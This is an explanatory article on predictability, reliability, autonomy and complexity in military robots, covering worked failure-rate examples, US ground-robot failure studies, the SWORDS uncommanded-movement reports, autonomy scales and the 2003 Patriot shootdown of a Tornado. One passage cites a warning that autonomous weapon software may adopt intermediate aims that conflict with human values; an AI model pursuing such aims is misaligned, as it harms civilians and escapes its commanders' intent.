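# Predictability, autonomy, reliability and complexity in military robots

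## Four properties, and why autonomy makes behaviour harder to predict

A military robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in them for an armed force, with no person on board. Examples include tracked vehicles that soldiers steer towards a suspected bomb, surveillance aircraft, uncrewed boats, and loitering munitions, which are drones that search an area and destroy a target by flying into it or releasing a charge. Some do almost nothing without a command, others navigate alone for hours, and a few can select a target and attack it.

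Armed forces want machines that can act without an operator because radio links fail or an enemy jams them, and because one person cannot steer five vehicles at once. They also want machines that seldom break down, cope with rubble and bad weather, and do what their users expect. These aims often conflict. A robot that finds its own way through a ruined street needs more sensors and software than one that a soldier steers, and the soldier finds it harder to predict where it will be in ten minutes.

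A United Nations Group of Governmental Experts has debated how to regulate weapons of this kind. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, submitted a paper on the engineering issues, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). The paper treats predictability and reliability as essential for complying with the law of war and for military command.

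### The four terms

Autonomy is the extent to which a machine selects and carries out actions without a human deciding each one. It comes in degrees and is a property of each function rather than of the whole machine. A drone may hold its altitude unaided and follow a route that a person drew, while its operator makes every decision about firing. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of research at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes autonomy as a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals. It separates autonomy from intelligence, the ability to work out the best course of action. A simple machine can therefore have more latitude than a sophisticated one whose owners tightly restrict what it may do.

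There is no generally agreed definition of a fully autonomous weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers and robots work together, finds that writers most often cite a United States directive, whose test is whether a weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. That test covers only targeting. According to an essay from Corvinak (2025), Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur, instead distinguished automated systems, which work in structured surroundings fixed in advance, from autonomous ones, which work in surroundings that change. By his definition, the same software could count as automated in a warehouse and autonomous in a street.

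Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function under stated conditions for a stated time. A figure such as "95% reliable" is incomplete without the function, conditions and time. It could describe a robot that drives a kilometre of dry road or one that crosses a minefield at night, and a result from the road is weak evidence about the minefield. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues similarly that a software incident rate is specific to one version of the measuring procedure and should not be treated as a property of the model alone. Engineers call the conditions for which they have designed and tested a system its operating envelope.

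Complexity is the number of parts, states and interactions in a machine, its task and its surroundings that affect how the machine behaves. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and the parts in any pair may interfere with each other through heat, vibration, radio noise or a shared computer. Spazian and colleagues therefore advise governments to examine a weapon as a system of systems, including its sensors and control screens, rather than examine only its software.

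Predictability is how well a given person can say in advance what a system will do and what effect it will have, including how it will fail. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, treat it as the question of what an AI system will do, whether the results are right or wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) similarly distinguishes predictability from reliability, since a failure can itself be predictable. Some writers, including the ethicist Wallach (2016) in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, use the word more narrowly. Wallach uses it to mean that a weapon behaves as anticipated and produces the intended result within the limits of its task.

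*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats predictability as one of four components of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and safety. The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which measures how often a system fails, from predictability, which concerns how it will perform in a particular circumstance. The ICRC's distinction is more useful for military robots because one property can increase while the other decreases.

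### Two robots

One robot can be less reliable than another but more predictable. In a hypothetical example, supply robot A completes 95% of its missions, and nobody has found a pattern in its failures. Robot B completes only 90%, because it always fails in fog, which covers 10% of missions, and always succeeds in clear air. B is less reliable, but a commander with an accurate weather forecast can tell in advance which B missions will fail, and can't do so for A.

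The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, quantifies this difference. A forecaster states a probability of success before each mission. Each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0, and the score is the average squared gap between forecast and result. Perfect forecasts score zero. The best forecast for A is 95% every time, which scores 0.95 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.05 × (0.95 − 0)², or 0.0475, on average.

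| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 95% | 90% |
| Best Brier score, forecaster knows the weather | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Best Brier score, forecaster does not know the weather | 0.0475 | 0.09 |

Without a weather report, B becomes the harder machine to predict. Predictability therefore depends on both the machine and the person trying to predict it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) formally defines unpredictability as the lowest average error that any predictor in a given family can reach with a limited budget of data and computing power. (Entropy is a related measure of an observer's uncertainty, expressed in bits.) The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One does worse as roads wind more and another as fog thickens, so a forecaster can predict the first well from the road alone and the second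 from the fog alone. Two more systems depend on both road and fog. Neither fact helps much with the remaining two, although a cleverer forecaster might one day find a pattern in their behaviour, and the same could be true of Robot A.

A commander who knows when one robot fails can send another in its place. Suppose the commander owns both robots and sends B out in clear air and A in fog. B completes all 900 clear missions, and A, if it does as well in fog as elsewhere, completes 95 of the other 100. The total is 995 out of 1,000, which neither robot could reach alone, but the commander can divide the missions this way only if someone has discovered B's weakness in fog. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "validity envelope" for the largest set of conditions in which a system's expected success stays above a chosen minimum and the error in forecasting it stays below a chosen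 maximum. For B, that set is clear air.

A robot that never works is perfectly predictable, so predictability does not justify every loss of success. The paper's goal is therefore the best available trade-off between the two. How much success a buyer should give up depends on whether a person supervises the machine. Rabanser and colleagues observe that software which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

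### Machine, surroundings and effects

Predicting what Robot B will do requires knowing both how the machine behaves in fog and whether fog is coming. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study, examines what it means for a military system to be predictable. UNIDIR's work on the subject covers the prediction of three things: the machine's technical behaviour, the environment in which it operates, and the effects that the two produce together.

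A landmine shows why these properties need to be treated separately. Its mechanism is about as predictable as any in warfare, because enough pressure on the plate sets off the charge. Who will cross the field, and when, is much less predictable. So the person who laid the mine cannot know whether it will kill a soldier next week, a farmer in ten years or nobody, even though the device works as its maker intended.

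The ICRC similarly distinguishes predictability in a narrow sense, knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, from predictability in a broad sense, knowing the outcome. It regards every autonomous system as unpredictable to some degree in the broad sense, because the surroundings trigger the system's actions. The user of an autonomous weapon may not know the specific target, or the time and place of the attack. Software built by machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense. A laboratory test on a clean floor mostly measures technical behaviour and can barely cover the environment and the effects. A buyer who reads "predictable" in a test report should ask which of the three the testers examined.

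### What changes when a person hands over a decision

Suppose a robot must carry medical supplies across a damaged village. Under remote control, the operator sees a wall on the camera and steers the robot left. Anyone who hears the command can predict the next few seconds, provided the motors work. If the robot navigates by itself, nobody chooses the left turn. Months earlier, a designer wrote a goal, perhaps to reach a given point quickly without hitting anything, or supplied recordings of good driving for the software to learn from. To predict the turn, an observer has to work out what the goal implies at this wall, in this light, with this much battery left.

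Goals also leave out things that matter. A robot told to cross the village quickly without hitting anything may still go through a yard where a family is sheltering. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that complex human values are very hard to encode, and that software may adopt intermediate aims that serve its main objective but conflict with those values. According to Spazian and colleagues, as a weapon makes more decisions between an order and its result, the time, type and intent of the order have a less direct causal connection with what the weapon does.

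A robot's surroundings vary in far more ways than any designer can list. Suppose that only 30 yes-or-no conditions affect the robot, such as whether it is raining, whether the ground is loose and whether smoke is in the air. They combine in 2³⁰ ways, about 1.07 billion. A team that tested one combination every second would need 34 years, and each further condition would double the time. Testing would be much quicker if every failure depended on at most two conditions. The team would then only have to cover the four possible settings of each of the 435 pairs, 1,740 in all, and a single test run covers many of them. But nobody knows beforehand that every failure is this simple, and the condition that matters may be missing from the list.

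UNIDIR's research on data comes to a similar conclusion. In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) argues that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in the field as they did in tests, and that some of their failures are inevitable and impossible to anticipate. In a UNIDIR press release, he calls their failure modes "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". This describes Robot A well, since it fails 50 times in a thousand and nobody can identify any of those failures in advance. It is too sweeping for Robot B, whose failures are just as inevitable but can be foreseen by anyone who has tested it in fog.

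Learned functions make forecasting harder because they contain no rule that a person can read. If a programmer writes a rule that the robot must stop when an obstacle comes within two metres, a colleague can apply it to a situation that neither of them has tried. A neural network that has learned to recognise obstacles from examples stores a large set of numbers instead, and the colleague cannot tell from reading them what the network will do with a wet tarpaulin. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) explains that a system frozen after training can still surprise its users if the training examples covered the range of possible inputs poorly, or if the system fitted those examples too closely. Some networks also carry an internal state from one moment to the next, so the same image can produce a different response depending on what came before it.

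Rabanser and colleagues measured how repeatable such software is. They gave 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, web research and customer service tasks, and ran every task five times. They switched off the deliberate randomness in the output where the models allowed it. For each task they took the share of successful runs, p, and computed (2p − 1)². The result is 1 when all runs agree, even if all of them fail, and 0 when runs split evenly. Four successes out of five give 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, perhaps because larger ones have more ways of solving a task. Office tasks are very different from operating a robot in a village, but the experiment shows that skill can improve without much improvement in repeatability, so buyers of learned robot software have reason to check repeatability too.

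People can sometimes predict what a robot will do without knowing the rule it follows. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), though pessimistic overall, compares intelligent systems with physical processes whose outcome people forecast without following each atom. A soldier may be unable to say which alley the supply robot will take and still be quite sure that it will arrive. Testers could also chart Robot B's failures in fog without any idea of the cause, which is a counterexample to the claim in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that nobody can control or measure what they do not understand. But without a rule to read, testers have to run trials, which cost more and only show how the robot behaves in similar conditions.

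Trials are less informative when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the test range. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, imagines a general who sends 50 units of one model into urban fighting, including one that has already been used in urban combat elsewhere. If that unit learned from the experience, it is no longer the machine the engineers tested, and the record of the other 49 is weak evidence of how it will behave. Its owners could stop the learning before deployment or test the unit again, but a machine that has stopped learning cannot adapt to the new city, and a second round of tests takes time that may not be available in a war.

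Other machines and people also respond to the robot. Spazian and colleagues point to hidden interactions, within a system and between autonomous systems, that create unintended feedback loops. Two supply robots can block an alley by each giving way to the other, even though both follow their rules perfectly. Accident theorists study deadlier failures of this kind. An enemy looks for such weaknesses deliberately. Once it learns that Robot B stops in fog, it can lay smoke. If fog and smoke together cover half of all missions, B's reliability drops from 90% to 50%, although the robot itself has not changed. The commander who knew the weather can still explain every failure, but the enemy can now cause failures when it chooses. Owners want a robot that they can predict and their opponents cannot, but the regular behaviour that helps owners predict it will often help their opponents too.

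### Parts, failures and spare parts

Autonomy usually adds parts. The steered robot needs a camera, a radio and motors, and the self-navigating one also needs range sensors, maps, computers and the software that joins them. If a mission succeeds only when every part works, and parts fail independently, the robot's reliability is the product of its parts' reliabilities. With 100 parts that each work 99% of the time, that product is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the robot fails on nearly two missions in three. For the robot to reach 99%, each part would have to work about 9,999 times in 10,000.

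Spare parts can also make the machine more reliable. If it carries two copies of every part, a function is lost only when both copies fail. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, and the reliability of the machine rises to 0.99. Buying two complete robots instead gives only a 0.60 chance that at least one gets through, because a single broken part still disables each robot.

The rise from 0.37 to 0.99 depends on the copies failing independently, and often they do not. They may share a battery, a batch of faulty connectors or a programming mistake. If one failure in ten affects both copies at once, a pair fails about 11 times in 10,000, and the machine's reliability falls to 0.90. The problem is worse for software, because two identical copies of a program that receive the same image will normally make the same mistake.

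Redundancy also adds complexity. The machine now has 200 parts and 19,900 possible pairs, about four times as many pairs as before, plus switches that must detect a failure and choose the healthy copy. Spazian and colleagues note that such measures can raise a system's complexity or weaken the operator's oversight, because people watch less closely when they trust a backup. So a designer may make a robot more reliable while making its remaining failures rarer, stranger and harder to foresee. It is easy to plan around B's foggy days, but not around a fault that appears once in several hundred missions, when a worn sensor and a slow switch coincide.

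### Where autonomy makes behaviour easier to predict

Autonomy does not always make behaviour harder to predict, and the clearest exceptions are simple tasks. An autopilot that holds altitude compares the measured height with the height the pilot set and corrects the difference. It does this the same way in the ninth hour as in the first. A tired person at the controls reacts late, then overcorrects, and does it differently each time. This argument rests on the structure of the task, which has one measured quantity and one correction, rather than on data comparing autopilots with tired pilots. It does not apply to deciding who in a crowd is a combatant.

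An autopilot is easier to predict because it deals with a limited range of conditions, and designers can sometimes limit the conditions for other functions too. The ICRC holds that limits on the task, the environment, the time and the area of operation make the consequences of using an autonomous system more predictable. For example, if the supply robot drives only by day, on one surveyed road, behind friendly lines, these rules might settle 20 of the 30 yes-or-no conditions. The remaining ten have 1,024 combinations, which the team could test in about 17 minutes at one test a second. Spazian and colleagues likewise think that constrained autonomy in specific tasks could be feasible and lawful, while machines that perform every step of a mission alone are probably neither. The ICRC is more doubtful about autonomous weapons, and questions whether they could comply with the law outside "the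 narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments".

The comparison with people also changes when an army deploys many machines at once. According to the Corvinak essay, people with the same training still act differently, whereas mass-produced weapons share hardware and software and therefore faults. Suppose 50 operators each make a serious mistake on 5% of days, independently of one another. On average, 2.5 of them make one each day. Now suppose 50 copies of a robot share a flaw that certain weather triggers on 5% of days. The average is still 2.5 failures a day, but all 50 robots fail together on one day in 20 and none fail on the other days. If testers have found the flaw, the commander can keep the robots in the depot when that weather occurs. Otherwise, the whole force may work without fault for weeks and then fail on the same day.

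## Counted failures and autonomy scales in United States ground robots

United States military engineers were arguing about how predictable a robot should be well before learned software reached the field. In 2001 the Navy wanted underwater vehicles that could find mines close to shore, and engineers at its research centre in San Diego turned to ground robots for guidance. For *Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Lessons Learned*, Blackburn, Laird and Everett (2001) gathered hundreds of lessons from more than 50 experts, then added ten issues of their own that they doubted everyone would agree with. Their main claims about predictability, simplicity and autonomy are among these ten, so those claims are the opinions of three experienced engineers and not a finding of the whole group.

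### Uncertainty, simplicity and automatic machines

Operators like to predict and control their robots accurately, and Blackburn and colleagues accept that this makes a robot safer among friendly troops. They conclude, however, that a robot's controller must contain some uncertainty if the robot is to survive, because an enemy can exploit predictable behavior. *The autonomy paradox* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) likewise notes that operators of highly autonomous machines often ask what the machine is doing and what it will do next, but that a highly predictable machine is vulnerable.

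The conclusion goes further than the argument requires. If a patrol robot takes one of eight roads at random each night, an enemy with a single ambush party has a one-in-eight chance of meeting it. The owners can draw the roads a month ahead and keep the list secret, so that they still know where the robot will be every night. Only the enemy has to be uncertain, a condition that researchers have since expressed mathematically for simulated robots. But a list can't cover events such as an attack, when the robot must dodge left or right at once. For these, its owners have to choose between a habit that an enemy can learn and a move that they can't predict themselves.

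Blackburn and colleagues recommend simple design solutions. They call a solution simple if it meets a few requirements without violating any of the system's others, and complicated if it meets some requirements but fits badly with the rest of the machine. They recommend simplicity because a person adapts to a new tool, while a robot has little or no capacity to do so. Engineers therefore have to partly redesign the robot each time they add a tool. A heavier arm, for example, changes the robot's balance and drains its battery sooner.

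Adaptive software can also hide faults. The developers of MDARS-I, an indoor security robot, noticed that a well-made adaptive behaviour could mask a steering fault that kept pulling the robot to the left. The robot went on working while the fault could grow unnoticed. Everett's remedy was software that compensates for a fault and also reports it. Without the report, the robot completes more missions for a while, but its eventual breakdown is harder to foresee.

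Blackburn and colleagues also distinguish automatic machines from autonomous ones. They describe an automatic process, such as a heater's thermostat, as one that responds to a trigger in a fixed way, whatever the consequences for the machine that contains it. Such a process is likely to fail outside the conditions its programmer planned for. In their account, an autonomous machine adjusts its responses to preserve itself, and the test of autonomy is survival. That test is too narrow for weapons, because a loitering munition may choose its target without any human decision and then destroy itself in the attack.

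Their warning about unplanned conditions does not depend on the survival test, and the Pentagon later made a similar distinction. *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy* (Grabowski and Rajkowski, 2013) surveyed more than 100 official documents, including a 2011 roadmap in which the Pentagon described automatic systems as fully preprogrammed and autonomous systems as directing themselves towards a goal.

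Blackburn and colleagues also argue that engineers cannot reach autonomy by gradually improving remotely controlled robots, because a human who stays in control hides the software's weaknesses. They say developers should start with robots that do very simple tasks entirely alone. Whether or not they are right about gradual improvement, human help also affects test results. If an operator corrects a robot's steering ten times on the way to its goal, the run counts as a success, but it overstates the software's ability unless someone also records the corrections.

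### How often the robots broke down

In the early 2000s Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy, computer scientists at the University of South Florida, counted how often ground robots failed. *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) covered 13 robots of seven models from three manufacturers over two years. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) extended the work to 15 robots and three years.

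| | Robots | Period | Mean time between failures | Availability | Failures in the control system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and Murphy, 2003 | 13 | 2 years | 8 hours | under 50% | 29% |
| Carlson and colleagues, 2004 | 15 | 3 years | 24 hours | 54% | 32% |

Mean time between failures is the total working time divided by the number of failures. Availability is the share of time a robot is fit to work. Suppose a robot works for 240 hours, breaks down ten times and spends 204 hours out of action. Its mean time between failures is 240 ÷ 10, or 24 hours, and its availability is 240 ÷ (240 + 204), or 54%. These inputs are invented, but both results match those from 2004, which suggests that a typical breakdown put a robot out of action for about 20 hours.

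If failures occur at a constant rate, a robot with a mean time between failures of 24 hours has only a 37% chance of working for 24 hours without one. The chance of working for t hours without a failure is e^(−t/m), where m is the mean time between failures and e is about 2.718. The same robot has a 72% chance of completing an eight-hour day, compared with 37% for a robot with the 2003 mean of eight hours. A robot needed at a random moment must also be working at the start. With a 24-hour mean and 54% availability, the chance that it is ready and then lasts eight hours is 0.54 × 0.72, or about 39%.

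The data give reasons to doubt the assumption of a constant rate. Carlson and colleagues found that the time between failures, the time to repair and the time out of action all varied widely, and they warned that their averages did not reliably predict future failures. Because the later study extended the earlier one, the rise in the mean from eight hours to 24 may reflect better robots or a few long spells without trouble.

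A wider survey, *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005), gave figures in the same range. It combined ten studies of 15 models in military and search-and-rescue work, and found a mean time between failures of 6 to 20 hours. One study covered the rescue effort at the World Trade Center, another covered the two years of regular use of 13 robots, and the other eight were field tests by an evaluation office at the US Army's Fort Leonard Wood. In the 1997 PANTHER study, testers recorded 35 failures in 32 days. That is one failure every 7.3 hours if the equipment ran eight hours a day, or one every 22 hours if it ran day and night. Failures per day therefore don't show how reliable a machine is unless the running hours are also known.

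The most common source of failure differed between studies. In the 2003 data, the platform (the body of the robot) accounted for 42% of failures among field robots. By 2004 the control system had become the most common source. Among the studies that Carlson and Murphy combined in 2005, effectors, the parts that act on the surroundings, accounted for 50% of failures in one, and the control system accounted for 54% in another. Common causes included unstable control systems, short radio range and too little bandwidth for the video that operators steer by. Designers had also built some platforms for a narrow range of conditions.

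Any failure count also depends on what counts as a failure. Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, attributes the spread between 6 and 20 hours to differences in that criterion. Her thesis classifies 44 examples from 13 studies, separating physical failures, which happen within the robotic system, from human failures, which it divides into slips and mistakes. In the usual sense of these terms, an operator who means to press "stop" but hits "forward" has made a slip, while one who deliberately drives onto a slope that is too steep has made a mistake. Slips were more common. The classification also records how a failure affected the task and whether people could repair it in the field. In two of the studies, they could repair two-thirds of the failures there. In another, 94% of failures halted the task until they were repaired.

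### What the averages leave out

A mean time between failures does not show whether a crew could foresee the next breakdown. One robot might break down after exactly 24 hours of work every time, while another fails at random with a mean of 24 hours. The first robot's crew could replace the worn part after 23 hours and never lose a mission. The other crew would have no good time to intervene and would lose more than a quarter of its eight-hour missions. The two robots would look equal in a report that lists only the mean. Buyers could tell them apart if testers also published the spread of the times and the conditions at each failure.

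An average also gives every failure the same weight. Suppose a robot fails once every 24 hours on average, and one of its faults, which makes it move without a command, appears once in 1,000 hours. That dangerous fault would account for only about one failure in 42. Eliminating it would raise the mean time between failures from 24 hours to 24.6, a change too small to notice in a field test. If the robot jerked for a second and then carried on, the testers might not log a failure at all. A robot can run for weeks without a breakdown and still do something its operator did not expect.

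### SWORDS: movement without a command

The Army ran into this problem with SWORDS, a version of the Talon bomb-disposal robot made by the Massachusetts company Foster-Miller and armed with an M249 light machine gun. A soldier drove the robot and controlled the gun through a terminal, and the software did not decide whom to shoot. According to Lemonodor's blog post *SWORDS* (2007), the Army first declared the robots ready in 2004 but held them back because they sometimes spun out of control. Users had tolerated the spinning when the robots handled bombs. Weak radio signals could also delay an operator's orders. This fits what Blackburn and colleagues had written about new tools, since adding a gun made the spinning dangerous.

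The plans shrank as the safety work went on. In January 2005 the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* reported that the Army would send 18 of the robots that spring. According to *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a paper by an Army officer at the Naval War College, the Army sent only three, and not until June 2007. *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007) reported that the Army had approved 80 under an urgent procedure but lacked the money for them.

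The story became famous in April 2008, after Kevin Fahey, the Army's programme executive for ground forces, told a robotics conference in Pittsburgh that the gun had started moving when it was not supposed to. Popular Mechanics reported that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield almost at once. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) went further and described a thwarted rebellion.

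Much of this was wrong, as Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) soon reported. Fahey told the blog by email that the robots were still deployed. Cynthia Black, a spokeswoman for Foster-Miller, called the story that the gun had moved without a command an urban legend. She acknowledged three uncommanded movements but said they all happened before the robot's safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another, and the company responded with duplicate wiring and double soldering. The third happened during a test in which a robot stood on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours. When its motor began to overheat, the robot switched the motor off and slid down the hill.

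The robots had stayed in Iraq but were not used as their makers intended. Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller vice president, said senior Army leaders were uncomfortable, for safety reasons, about sending them on combat missions, so the robots sat in fixed positions behind sandbags. He asked why anyone would not simply put the gun on a tripod. In National Defense, a trade magazine, Fahey said technical concerns had halted their use. The turret had moved without a command, and although no gun had fired by itself, "everybody lost confidence in it". Shay quotes an Army project official as saying the robots had done surveillance and guard duty but had not used the gun in combat.

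Fahey and the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, agree that SWORDS robots had moved without a command. They disagree about whether the gun was involved, and Fahey did not say in his published remarks when the turret moved. Foster-Miller had a commercial interest in saying that every incident happened before certification, and the Army, as Shay notes, never publicly stated exactly what happened. There is good evidence that the robots moved without a command during development, but none of these accounts establishes that they did so in Iraq.

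SWORDS had almost no autonomy but was still unpredictable. An operator who knew every command could still be wrong about what the robot would do, because a wire or a joint might fail between the command and the motor. In the slide down the hill, by contrast, every part of the safety response worked. The cut-out protected an overheating motor, as it would on level ground, but on a steep slope this released the robot. The cut-out fits Blackburn and colleagues' earlier description of an automatic process as one that acts without regard to the consequences for its host. A brake that engages when the motor stops might have prevented the slide, as might a rule against parking on steep ground, but more reliable wiring would not have.

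Duplicate wires made the known faults less likely but could not rule out others. Suppose the Army had wanted 95% confidence that uncommanded movement happened less than once in 1,000 hours. It would have needed about 3,000 hours without an incident, because at a constant rate of one per 1,000 hours, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 hours is e⁻³, or about 5%. Three robots each running eight hours a day would take 125 days to reach that total, while 80 would take less than five. Even then, a trial on flat ground could not have revealed the slide. Quinn said the Army also lacked tactics for armed ground robots and could not develop any until it had enough robots to train with.

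### Scoring autonomy

If a remotely operated machine can surprise its users, a buyer cannot judge a robot's predictability from its autonomy alone. Buyers still need a way to describe what they are asking a machine to do alone. In 2003 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a United States government laboratory, began to coordinate work on a framework called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS. It scores a robot on three axes: the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its surroundings, and its independence from human help. Each axis combines several measurements. The mission score includes measurements such as the number of subtasks and decisions, and the environment score covers terrain, weather and moving objects. The score for human independence depends partly on how much time and effort operators spend on the robot. A summary scale runs from 0, for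 remote control, to 10.

For example, a robot truck might follow a convoy along an empty highway and then through a crowded town. Its score for human independence here is the share of driving time without an operator's control, in tenths, which is much cruder than the full framework. The truck drives itself for 54 minutes of each hour on the highway, so it scores 9 there, and for 18 minutes of each hour in town, where it scores 3. The other scores are invented, but they reflect the extra decisions and the traffic in town.

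| | Highway | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | 3 | 5 |
| Environmental complexity | 3 | 7 |
| Human independence | 9 | 3 |
| Simple average | 5 | 5 |

The truck averages 5 both on the highway and in town, although the operator can mostly leave it alone on the highway and has to drive it most of the time in town. The result also depends on the weights. If human independence counts double, the highway scores higher, at 6 to the town's 4.5. If the environment counts double instead, the town scores higher, at 5.5 to the highway's 4.5. Measurement can't establish which weights are correct, so the three separate scores are more useful than any single level calculated from them.

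*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, rejected levels more broadly. The task force reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" and found them of little help to designers. It argued that the studies drew too much attention to the computer and too little to its collaboration with the operator. It also objected that such scales falsely imply discrete levels of machine intelligence, and suggest that designers can build a vehicle to operate at one level for a whole mission. The convoy truck illustrates the problem, since its score for human independence drops from 9 to 3 when it reaches the edge of town.

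The board's replacement asks designers to look at a system from three sides, and to state which mental tasks belong to the human and which to the computer:

- **Cognitive echelon** concerns the level of command at which a decision arises. In the convoy, the truck might keep its own distance from the vehicle ahead, while the convoy commander chooses the route and headquarters decides whether the convoy leaves at all.
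- **Mission timeline** concerns how this division of work changes from one phase to the next. The truck may steer on the highway and return control before the first junction in town, and the designers must then make sure that the operator has time to take over.
- **Human-machine system trade spaces** concern what a design gives up. A tightly planned route saves fuel, for instance, but leaves little slack if someone blocks a bridge.

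The board also proposed a definition, quoted by Grabowski and Rajkowski, under which a capability is autonomous if people delegate it to the machine. By this definition the motor cut-out on SWORDS was autonomous, whereas Blackburn and colleagues would call it automatic. The board regarded such disputes as a waste of time and money. Its definition makes it easier to list what a machine may do unaided, but a designer still needs the older distinction between automatic and autonomous to ask what happens when a machine gives a fixed response in a situation that nobody planned for.

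ALFUS avoids part of the board's criticism. It scores a robot for a particular mission and environment, so a user can give the convoy truck one set of scores for the highway and another for the town. Its human axis accounts for the operator's work, although a score of 3 does not show who decides what or how quickly the operator must react at a handover. People can also use autonomy levels without wanting more autonomy. In Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a volume for NATO, Theunissen and Suarez find that high levels are often undesirable and prefer a combination of human and autonomous control for many tasks.

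The best argument for autonomy scales is that buyers need a measure they can specify and testers can check. The board's framework helps a team ask good questions, but it does not produce a score that competing trucks can be tested against. Scores for the mission and the surroundings can also supply the "stated conditions" that any reliability figure requires. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* takes a step in this direction by extending mean time to failure to include the effects of operating conditions.

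Pooling failures from different settings can understate the risk of a trip. Suppose the convoy truck fails once in 100 hours on the highway and once in ten hours in town, and that its testers did 90% of their driving on the highway. Their pooled average would be one failure in about 53 hours, which implies a 7% chance of failure on a four-hour trip. For a trip with three hours of highway and one hour of town, the chance is actually 12%. A convoy commander can calculate this only if the testers kept separate counts for the two settings.

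## Why Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

The Patriot air defence system's performance also depends on the setting. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries performed well against Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the three men on board. Soldiers sit at Patriot's controls, so it is not strictly a robot, but its software can classify a target and fire at it. The losses therefore show what can go wrong when people supervise a weapon's decisions instead of making them.

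### What the crew could decide

A battery's radar detects an object and follows its path, which operators call a track. Software compares the track with stored criteria and labels the object on a screen, for instance as a ballistic missile or as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. One criterion comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a radio query and equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code. Crews also consider where a ballistic missile will land. In 2003 they let six Iraqi missiles pass because of where they would land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

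In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, but has few other ways to influence an automatic engagement.

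Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear attack, a mistaken shot matters much less than a missed missile. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. Units did use it in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. According to Hawley, that war left the Army overconfident, and it then reduced its crews' training and experience.

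### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The aircraft had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

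The inquiry found that the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. A jet descending to land could meet them. Programmers had based the criteria on missiles available anywhere in the world, and criteria based on the known threat from Iraq would have been narrower.

The Tornado's IFF had also failed, most likely because it lost power. Ground crew had found it working before the engines started, and the navigator later checked that the switches were set correctly, but the cockpit did not necessarily display a power failure. There were procedures for flying without IFF, but the crew thought theirs was working and so had no reason to follow them. Coalition aircraft used both an encrypted code, Mode 4, and a simpler one, Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes.

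The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider view of the airspace that might have helped them recognise a returning friendly jet. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, referring to the battery's separation from its headquarters, not the autonomy of its software.

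If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms.

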